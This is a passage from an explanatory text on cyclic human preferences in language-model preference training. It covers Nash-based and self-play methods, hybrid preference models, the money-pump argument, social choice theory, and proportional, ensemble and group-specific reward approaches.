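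SPO rewards a response by its Borda score against the model's current output, so the reward changes as the model does. If the model starts by writing all three responses equally often, C has the highest win rate with the ten raters, so the model shifts towards C. Because B beats C, B then wins more often, and the model shifts towards B, later towards A, and then back to C. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy over training approaches the Nash policy, even if the current policy keeps circling. Their practical algorithm returns the version that performs best on validation data, which may be far from the average if the policy is still circling.

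Munos and colleagues deal with the circling by having the model compete against a blend of its current policy and the model it started from, a method they call Nash-MD. They prove that the current policy converges to the penalised equilibrium when the policy is a simple table of probabilities. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). At τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the values in their main experiment, this bound is about 12.5, too loose to be informative. The experiment also used neural networks and a simplified version of the method, so the proof doesn't strictly apply.

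### Summaries judged by a language model

The experiment used Reddit posts with human comparisons of their summaries. Munos and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 comparisons to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. It reached about 78 percent accuracy on a high-confidence test set, compared with 76 percent for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size.

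They then trained summarising models against these two models for 10,000 steps. Another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of trained models. The table shows how often it preferred the game-trained model's summary to the reward-trained model's. The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the reward-trained model |
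|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 14.8% |

The best setting won clearly, but pure self-play did no better than the reward-trained model, and training only against the starting model did much worse. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was meant to show that the method is practical, not superior. The two approaches used different preference models and different penalties, 0.008 for the game and 0.05 for the reward.

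These results don't show that cycles caused the difference, because the researchers didn't identify cycles in the human comparisons or report results separately for prompts that had them. The final evaluation produced a cycle among the trained models, but all three results are within the margin of error of a tie. The reward-trained model beat the self-play model 51.1 percent of the time, the self-play model beat a version with averaged weights 51.2 percent of the time, and that version beat the reward-trained model 51.0 percent of the time.

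Even a well-measured cycle among models would not show that raters have cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with responses numbered 1 to 9, where raters always prefer the higher number. One model writes 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second writes 1, 6 and 8, and a third writes 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The Nash policy would still write 9 every time, because 9 beats every other response.

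### Self-play on synthetic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small decision problems and simulated robots, and compared it with a Bradley–Terry reward model that they kept updating during training. All the preferences were synthetic, and they tested noise and mixed populations as separate conditions.

In the mixed-population condition, a program repeatedly chose among three actions and received feedback from three groups in varying proportions. The main text describes each group's preferences as transitive. According to the appendix, each group prefers one action to another and is indifferent on the other pairs, as in Munos and colleagues' diversity example. After 50 million steps, SPO's average choices nearly matched the Nash policy, while the reward-based method typically settled on a single action.

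Another test built the cycle into a single preference rule. A simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane, and the rule compared where two runs ended. An end point lost to any other that was up to 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. The rule also rewarded getting at least 10 units from the centre. With SPO, the robot's end points swept around the full circle during training. This test is the closest the experiments come to a systematic individual cycle, and SPO produced a mixture, as it had with the three groups.

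To test noise, Swamy and colleagues generated preferences from a true reward, so there was no underlying cycle, and flipped each preference with a fixed probability. SPO did about as well as the reward-based method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Flipping every preference at the same rate doesn't change the Nash policy, but it makes the policy harder to learn from a limited number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise. Their version of SPO didn't fit a separate model.

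None of these experiments used human cycles with a known cause. The summary data came from people, but nobody checked the raters for consistency. In the control experiments, the cause was known because the researchers wrote the preferences. No experiment combined flipped labels with a cyclic population, so the results don't show how well self-play would find a real cycle in noisy answers.

### Newer preference models

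A preference model that takes two responses together as input can represent any cycle, but ranking K responses takes on the order of K² comparisons. The general preference model described in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* avoids this by giving each response a vector v of 2d numbers. The log-odds of preferring response i to response j are vᵢᵀWvⱼ, where W is a matrix that makes the result change sign when i and j are swapped. With two numbers per response, the vectors can be arrows on a circle. If the arrows for responses A, B and C point 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next around the circle by the same amount.

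This model cannot always represent a response that beats everything in a cycle. On a circle, a response beats another only if it is less than half a turn away in a particular direction, so no response can beat three evenly spaced rivals at once. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that representing such a winner takes at least four numbers per response, and that for any fixed vector size, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all of it.

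The paper's own method, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score r to the vector:

log-odds of i over j = rᵢ − rⱼ + vᵢᵀWvⱼ

A response with a high enough score can then beat a whole cycle. The two parts resemble the score part and circular part of HodgeRank, but they add up to log-odds instead of margins. The two parts fit the ten raters' answers exactly if A, B and C have scores of −0.15, 0 and 0.15, respectively, and the circular part adds 0.55 at every step of the cycle.

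In the theory, the two parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. The paper scales every vector to length one and assumes they are spread evenly in all directions. If trained vectors cluster in one direction, the circular part also affects the overall ranking, and a developer can't use its size to measure the amount of cyclic preference in the data.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* pairs this model with a training method that starts with the score part and gradually adds the circular part. It reports a gain of 1.23 percent on RewardBench 2 with the small model Gemma-2B-it. Its trained language model reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard. These benchmarks measure how well the preference model picks good responses and how well the language model writes them, not whether the circular part reflects cyclic raters,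 disagreeing camps or noise.

Another variant, multiplayer Nash preference optimization, trains a policy against several opponents at once. These opponents are other policies, such as earlier versions of the model, and don't represent groups of raters. If the payoff is the policy's average result against the opponents, all scored with the same pooled matrix, then playing several opponents is equivalent to playing a mixture of them, so the three-response cycle has the same symmetric solution as before.

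None of these methods uses rater identity.

| Method | Input from the comparisons | Uses rater identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | Predicted preference between two responses | No |
| Self-play preference optimization | Win rates among the model's own responses | No |
| General preference model | Winning and losing response | No |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model | Winning and losing response | No |
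| Multiplayer Nash optimization | Preferences between policies' responses | No |

The hybrid model can distinguish a cycle from a ranking, but not Pool 1's cycle from Pool 3's, because both pools produce the same records. A developer could fit any of these models to each group of raters separately, but would first have to identify the groups some other way.

### A guarantee about average welfare

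Another argument for maximal lotteries doesn't depend on cycles. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues about raters' average satisfaction. Each rater gives every response a hidden score between 0 and 1, and welfare is the average score across raters. A rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(η × the score difference), so raters prefer the lower-scored response less often when η is larger. The theorem concerns a policy's distortion, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the policy's own, in the worst case consistent with the pooled matrix.

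A maximal lottery has a distortion of at most about η/2 when η is large. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a lower distortion, apart from terms that become negligible as η grows. Always giving the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and possibly as much as a multiple of η².

An example shows where η/2 comes from. Let η be 10, and suppose one rater in a hundred scores C at 1 and A at 0, while everyone else scores A at 0.0021 and C at 0. The first rater almost always chooses C. The others choose almost at random, but there are enough of them to give A a tiny majority, about 50.02 percent. The Nash policy therefore always writes A, even though A's average score is 0.0021 and C's is 0.01, nearly five times as high. This happens because a strong preference counts for at most one vote, so many raters with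 faint preferences can outweigh a few with strong ones.

The guarantee is therefore the best available for this kind of data, but it can still allow a large loss. It also assumes that each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with one score per response and a chance of error that depends on the difference between scores. Such raters can disagree, and their pooled answers can form a cycle, but no individual rater can have a systematic cycle.

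Pools 2 and 3 fall outside the theorem because scores can't reproduce a cycle. Pool 1 fits only as a limiting case. Its raters never slip, which requires η to be infinite, and the bound on distortion is then infinite too. The guarantee is more useful for raters who have rankings and sometimes slip.

Halpern and colleagues add that the result extends to training with a KL penalty, for any base model and any strength of penalty. The trained policy is then compared with the best policy that is at least as close to the base model. A base model that rarely writes the response raters would like most can therefore limit welfare even when the guarantee holds.

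## Deciding whether to correct a cycle or keep it

Knowing what caused a cycle doesn't settle whether it is a fault. Cycles caused by slips are easy to judge, because the rater would take the slips back. Deciding what to do is harder for a cycle that one rater repeats when asked again, or for a Condorcet cycle, where nobody has made a mistake.

### The money pump

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. In this argument, a person starts with C and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the preferred option.

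1. A trader offers B in exchange for C and a dollar. The person prefers B and accepts.
2. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a dollar, and the person accepts.
3. The trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the person accepts.

The person has C again and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. Someone with a ranking is safe, because each swap moves them up it and they stop swapping once they reach the top.

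A person with foresight might avoid the loss. Suppose they know that these three offers are coming and that the trader will leave if they refuse one. They would accept the third offer, so if they accepted A at the second, they would end up with C. They prefer the B they already have, so they refuse the second offer. They have paid one dollar to move from C to B, which is a fair price by their own preferences.

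This defence fails if the trader keeps coming back. Suppose there are exactly three rounds, and in each one the trader offers whatever the person prefers to what they have. In the last round, they accept. In the second round, holding B, they can accept A and finish with C, or refuse and finish with A. They prefer C to A, so they accept. In the first round, too, accepting leads to C and refusing leads to A, so they accept and lose three dollars in all, knowing what will happen. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published an argument of this kind in 2000. The person can avoid the loss only by planning to refuse and sticking to the plan, even when an offer looks attractive.

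A different reply is that the options change with the comparison. Suppose A is a confident solution to a maths problem, B is a cautious partial solution, and C is a clumsy solution that exposes an error in A. A rater might prefer A to B because A looks complete, B to C because B is better written, and C to A because C reveals the error. The pump wouldn't work on this rater, who would no longer pay to swap B for A after reading C. But if every new comparison created new options, no set of answers could be inconsistent. A developer can test the explanation by showing the rater all three responses and then repeating the questions, which should remove a cycle caused by missing information.

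Some people would defend the cycle. Under Tversky's rule for choosing between job applicants, each judgment is reasonable, and the cycle appears because two negligible differences add up to one that matters. The money pump shows that someone who follows the rule could lose money in a series of trades, but it doesn't show which of the three judgments is wrong or how to correct them.

A preference cycle can cost a developer money even though nobody trades with the raters. If three responses form a cycle and the developer keeps retraining a model to write whichever one beats its current response, the developer pays for each round, and after three rounds the model is back to writing the first response. This can happen even when all the raters are consistent.

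### Can a group be irrational?

A group that decides by majority vote is open to the same trick. In Pool 1, which has three camps, two thirds of the members vote for each swap, and after three swaps every member has paid three dollars for the option the group began with. If that makes a person irrational, the group may seem irrational too.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a group could avoid this by combining individual rankings into a social ranking that meets similar standards of rationality (Public Choice Society, 2024). He proved that no voting rule can guarantee such a ranking under conditions that seem mild. With at least three options, a rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking must do at least one of these: override a unanimous preference, let other options affect how the group ranks a pair, or give one person's ranking the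 final say. Majority voting on each pair does none of these, but it sometimes produces a cycle. Bradley–Terry training always produces a ranking, but it lets other responses affect how a pair is ranked, as the paraphrases of B showed.

James Buchanan argued in a 1954 article that a group isn't a person and has no aims of its own, so it makes little sense to ask whether its choices are rational. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) quotes his statement that voting and the market rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility." Buchanan also saw an advantage in cycles, because they prevent any one majority from getting its way permanently.

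He developed the objection with Gordon Tullock in a 1962 book, one chapter of which is on Econlib as *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They describe a group decision as the result of applying an agreed rule to separate choices, and see no reason to expect or want such results to be orderly. But they assume that individuals have transitive rankings, because otherwise they couldn't explain the order they see in markets and politics. Of the cycles in Pools 1 and 3, only Pool 3's is puzzling on this view.

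Buchanan and Tullock also expect people to choose less carefully when their choice doesn't decide the outcome. A paid rater is in that position, since their answer is one of thousands and they will probably never use the model. This is a reason to check a rater's cycle for careless mistakes before treating it as a considered view.

Buchanan's objection is persuasive about the data, because a Condorcet cycle contains no error to correct. But the developer still has to decide what the model will write, and the group's members lose money if the group keeps switching options around the cycle. A developer who trains a single reward model gives the group a ranking by default, even if no rater holds that ranking.

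### Correcting each rater first

Pooled answers can still form a cycle after each rater has been made consistent. Suppose three raters all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each can become consistent by reversing one of these answers. Reversing C over A gives the ranking A>B>C, reversing A over B gives B>C>A, and reversing B over C gives C>A>B. If each rater reverses a different answer, a majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

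| What the raters reverse | Their new rankings | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| All three reverse C over A | A>B>C, three times | Everyone agrees that A is best |
| Two reverse C over A, one reverses A over B | A>B>C twice, B>C>A once | A beats B and C, two to one |
| Each reverses a different answer | A>B>C, B>C>A, C>A>B | The cycle remains, two to one at each step |

In the last row, the raters have become Pool 1. Every rater is now consistent, but the pooled preferences still form a cycle, which is now a Condorcet cycle. In the middle row, there is no cycle, but the training methods differ on the winner. A and B have equal Borda scores, so a Bradley–Terry model scores them equally, while the Nash policy always outputs A.

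If three raters each pick an answer to reverse at random, they all pick different answers in 6 of 27 cases, so the cycle remains 22 percent of the time. With many raters it almost always remains, because about a third of them end up with each ranking and no ranking has a majority. The correction only reduces the majority on each pair from 100 percent to about 67 percent.

Software that corrects raters automatically can create a false consensus. If it breaks ties by list order, it will rank A>B>C for every rater, and the data will show unanimous support for A. Listing B or C first would have produced unanimous support for that response instead. It is better to show raters their own cycle and ask which answer they would change, and to keep the original answers in case many raters can't say.

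### Matching the response to the diagnosis

The table lists the main choices and the risk of acting on a wrong diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | What the developer can do | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Repeat questions and fit one score per response | The model overrides a consistent minority |
| Systematic individual cycles | Ask about each criterion separately, or have the rater rank the whole set | A forced ranking hides indecision |
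| Condorcet cycle | Use a lottery, separate rewards for groups, personalization or a stated tie-breaking rule | The model randomizes over confusion, or learns groups that don't exist |
| Unknown | Collect linked triples before choosing | The extra answers may turn out to be unnecessary |

Repeating each comparison removes most cycles caused by slips. If a rater with one ranking errs on 10 percent of comparisons, taking the majority of three independent answers cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent and the share of circular triads from 9 to 2.7 percent. A single score per response is then a reasonable summary of the rater's preferences.

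Dropping unreliable raters is cheaper, but it can also remove people who hold a minority view. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank A>B>C and 40 percent rank C>B>A, and a developer drops anyone who disagrees with the majority on at least two of the three pairs. This removes the entire minority, but someone who tosses a coin for every answer has a 50 percent chance of staying. Checking raters against their own repeated answers avoids this mistake. It can still shift the results, because consistent and inconsistent raters may hold different opinions, as they did in Ghafouri and colleagues' data on harmful prompts.

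For a systematic individual cycle, asking the rater about each criterion separately shows which criteria conflict. Suppose three responses score 2, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 6, 4 and 2 for writing. Ranking them by a weighted total removes the cycle, but the developer who chooses the weights is settling a trade-off that the rater didn't. The first response comes top if accuracy counts for less than twice as much as writing, the third comes top if it counts for more, and all three tie if it counts for exactly twice as much.

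Asking the rater to rank all the responses together lets the rater decide the trade-off. But a rater with no settled view will still produce a ranking, so the developer should ask for the ranking again on another day. If the order changes, recording a tie is more honest than recording either ranking.

A lottery is a poor response to one person's cycle. If a company adapts a writing assistant to a single editor with cyclic preferences, a Nash policy randomizes among the options in the cycle. This makes the assistant unpredictable, and there are no other groups with different preferences to benefit from the variety.

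The diagnosis can also be less clear when the rater is a language model. Chawla and colleagues warn that pooling a model's answers can make its preferences look stable even when it ranks the options differently in separate conversations. Correcting the pooled answers would hide that variation without removing it from the model.

For a Condorcet cycle, a lottery is easiest to defend when users make many low-stakes requests and variety does no harm. For medical or legal questions, where people need the same answer each time, a stated tie-breaking rule is safer. One such rule picks the response whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin. With camps of 40, 30 and 30 percent, this is A, which loses to C by 60 to 40, while B and C each lose a comparison by 70 to 30, but the camp that ranks A last then gets its last choice every time.

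Borda scoring, which ordinary reward models follow, is another tie-breaking rule. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes it as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and notes the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Tie-breaking rules can disagree. For the ten raters in the earlier example, Borda picks C, while the smallest-defeat rule leaves B and C tied. Developers should therefore choose the rule before they see which response it favours.

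### Stackelberg learning

Stackelberg learning keeps the cycle and uses it to offer a user alternatives. Pásztor and colleagues train a language model in two roles. The Leader answers the prompt. The Follower is given the prompt and the Leader's answer, and is trained to write an answer that raters would prefer to the Leader's. The Leader learns to write answers that are hard to improve on. One model can play both roles, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower.

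Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the Leader picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest, so it follows the tie-breaking rule above. With Condorcet's three camps, it picks the largest camp's favourite. The Follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A.

Training uses everyone's pooled preferences, but a single user can keep asking for another answer until satisfied. If the camps are equal and the user ranks A>B>C, two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56 percent of the time, and three draws include it 70 percent of the time. With Stackelberg learning, the user sees A within two answers 67 percent of the time and always within three. Much of this advantage comes from not repeating an answer, since a Nash policy that avoided repeats would match these rates.

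The refinement doesn't help every minority. If 60 percent of raters rank A>B>C and 40 percent rank C>B>A, no answer beats A with a majority, so the ideal Follower answers A with A. A user from the minority could keep asking for improvements and never see C. By contrast, a user with cyclic preferences prefers each new answer to the last, but the fourth is the same as the first, as in the money pump.

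Pásztor and colleagues tested the method with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people score responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated the attributes as five raters, trained a reward model for each, and took the share of the five that favoured one response over another. With 20 responses per prompt, 57 percent of prompts had a cycle. Each reward model ranks the responses consistently, so these are Condorcet cycles that come from pooling criteria rather than people.

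At 0.5 billion parameters, the Follower's answers beat the Leader's 60.5 percent of the time and a Nash-trained model's 59.4 percent of the time. The Leader's own answers tied with the Nash-trained model's. The same preference model was used to train the models and to compare their answers. The Follower's advantage over Nash training disappeared in larger models, even though the Follower had a first draft to work from. It won 51.1 percent of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 49.3 percent at 3 billion.

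The researchers also selected the best of several answers for each attribute. Against the untrained model with the same number of answers, the Stackelberg model won 73.8 percent of the time with one answer, 77.3 percent with two and 76.5 percent with five. The Nash-trained model stayed at about 72 percent. A reward-trained model fell from 59.4 to 33.8 percent because it kept repeating the same refusal.

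In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower had a length-controlled win rate of 44.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 35.0 percent for the Leader. But its accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, was 61.9 percent, against 71.7 percent for the Leader. None of the experiments involved a live user, and the Follower receives no information about what the user disliked, though Pásztor and colleagues suggest adding such feedback in future work.

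### Population-proportional alignment

Some developers may want each response to appear in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a way to approximate this from the pooled matrix. The matrix doesn't reveal how many raters rank a response first, but it does set a ceiling. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to every rival, so their share can't exceed the share that prefers A to its toughest rival:

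uᵢ = the smallest P(i>j) over all rivals j

The method gives response i a probability of uᵢ/Σuⱼ, which is proportional to its ceiling uᵢ. If all raters have rankings, each response's probability is at least its share of first choices divided by Σuⱼ.

With camps of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the ceilings are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They add up to 1, so they must equal the true shares, and the policy matches the camps exactly, whereas the Nash policy is 40, 20 and 40 percent. For the ten raters, the ceilings are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and the policy is 27, 36 and 36 percent. The true shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent, but a population with shares of 30, 40 and 30 percent would give the same matrix, and the policy is a compromise between the two.

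If the ceilings add up to less than 1, some raters must be cyclic, because the shares of consistent raters who put each response first would add up to 1. In a cycle of three, the ceilings add up to 3 − S, where S is the sum of the shares around the cycle. This is less than 1 exactly when S is above 2, so the check is equivalent to the earlier test. It does not flag Pool 3, and the method gives each response a third of the probability even though none of the raters has a first choice.

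Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often the policy's choice beat a randomly chosen film, and how closely the policy matched people's first choices. For the second measure, they divided each film's probability under the policy by its share of first choices and took the lowest result.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio |
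|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash policy | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional policy | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The proportional policy gives up a lot of majority support. An added parameter, β, moves the policy gradually towards the smallest-defeat rule, and at high values of β the policy matches reward training on both measures. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always choose a Condorcet winner.

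Their results with language models are weaker. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about favourite colours, using ten colours and 1,000 simulated raters. The lowest ratio was 0.09 for the proportional method and zero for DPO. They also used one set of instructions, Alpaca-GPT4, with GPT-4.1 supplying the comparisons. When they grouped preferences by expertise, the ratio was 0.14 for the proportional method and 0.13 for DPO. When they grouped them by style, the ratios were 0.50 and 0.38. GPT-4.1 also classified the trained models' answers, which adds noise to the measurement.

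The method handles rater errors and paraphrases poorly. If everyone ranks A>B>C but errs 10 percent of the time, the ceilings are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the policy outputs C, everyone's last choice, 9 percent of the time. If a developer adds an exact copy of B to the ten raters' comparisons, both copies get a ceiling of 0.4, and B's total probability rises from 36 to 53 percent. A language model can paraphrase an answer indefinitely, so the developer would need to group similar answers before applying the method. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method based on the pooled matrix can guarantee a ratio above 2/M in every case, where M is the number of responses.

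### Reward ensembles

A reward ensemble uses several reward models, each with a consistent ranking, to represent disagreement among raters. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) choose the models and their weights to match how raters split on each pair. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, models with 70 percent of the weight should score A higher.

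Finding a perfect match is computationally hard, even for one prompt with a known matrix, so the researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model on the share of raters who preferred each response, and each later one on the gap between those shares and the ensemble's votes. After each addition, they adjust all the weights. A developer can then train a language model on each reward. The developer can show users several answers, let them pick a model that suits them, or choose a model at random according to the weights.

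Only one ensemble perfectly matches the matrix that the three pools share. It has three equally weighted models, with the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, which correspond to Pool 1's camps. Pool 3 would produce the same ensemble, but there the models would describe three groups that don't exist. If the share at each step of the cycle were 70 percent, no ensemble could match it, and the remaining error would be a sign of cyclic raters.

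An ensemble can also represent rating errors as a minority with opposing preferences. Suppose everyone ranks A>B>C but errs on 10 percent of comparisons, so the preferred option in each pair wins 90 percent of the time. An ensemble can match these shares exactly by giving 90 percent of the weight to a model that ranks A>B>C and 10 percent to one that ranks C>B>A. Choosing a model at random according to these weights would then give users C, everyone's last choice, a tenth of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe how to remove models that disagree too much with the population, which could remove the C>B>A model. But if a tenth of the raters really did rank C>B>A and the rest ranked A>B>C, the shares would be identical, so the same step could remove the minority's view.

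The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets. They compared the squared error of the ensembles' votes with the lowest error possible for a single model that votes with the majority on every pair. Ensembles of two to four models had lower error on all four datasets, and the gains tailed off at around six models.

That is a low bar when raters often disagree. Two models with opposite rankings and equal weights split evenly on every pair without having learned anything, yet their error is lower than the best single model's whenever the average majority is below 75 percent. The average majority is 63 percent in MultiPref and 74 percent in HelpSteer2, so the results for PersonalLLM (76 percent) and Reddit summaries (84 percent) are more informative. PersonalLLM's votes come from models, so the Reddit summaries are the best evidence about people.

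Low agreement doesn't prove that raters have different values either. Four raters tossing coins would produce an average majority of 69 percent, which is higher than MultiPref's figure for about four raters per pair. Halpern and colleagues don't claim to recover real groups. Their method assumes that every rater is consistent, and it matches only pairwise preferences, so it may misstate how many people rank each response first.

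### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

If a developer knows who gave each answer, separate reward models can give each group what it wants. In Shirali and colleagues' example of what a single model can miss, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. With the example's scores, medium summaries beat both long and short ones by 50.3 to 49.7 percent. Reward training and the Nash policy both favour medium summaries, although two thirds of the users would be much happier with another length.

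Knowing each rater's type doesn't make it easy to train one model for everyone. Shirali and colleagues prove that a DPO-style loss can find the best policy for the average user if every type judges every pair, but the loss can use only the comparisons on which all types agree. Pool 1 has no such comparisons, because every pair divides the camps two to one. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

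The developer also has to find the groups. Demographic categories are a weak guide because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The developer can instead infer groups from the raters' answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions a version of DPO that does this with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating each rater's group and retraining a model for each group.

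Inferred groups may reflect only noise. Suppose a developer sorts Pool 2's raters by their first three answers and puts everyone who answered A>B>C in one group. These raters have no ranking, so only 15 percent of them will give the same three answers next time, and two thirds will prefer C to A. In Pool 1, everyone in such a group would give the same answers again. The developer should keep a later session out of the training data, and use separate models only if the groups predict the answers in that session better than the pooled shares do.

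Personalizing for each user avoids group labels but requires more answers from each person. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be better than personalization where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### When the cause is unknown

A developer who has only anonymous comparisons should collect linked triples, with some repeats, before deleting answers or training separate models. Prompts where the cycle includes the best responses are a sensible place to start.

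If the model has to ship before the cause of a cycle is known, the developer can use a stated tie-breaking rule and keep every original answer. The developer can then change the rule after a later diagnosis. Deleting answers as errors would remove the evidence needed to tell whether a minority of raters meant them.
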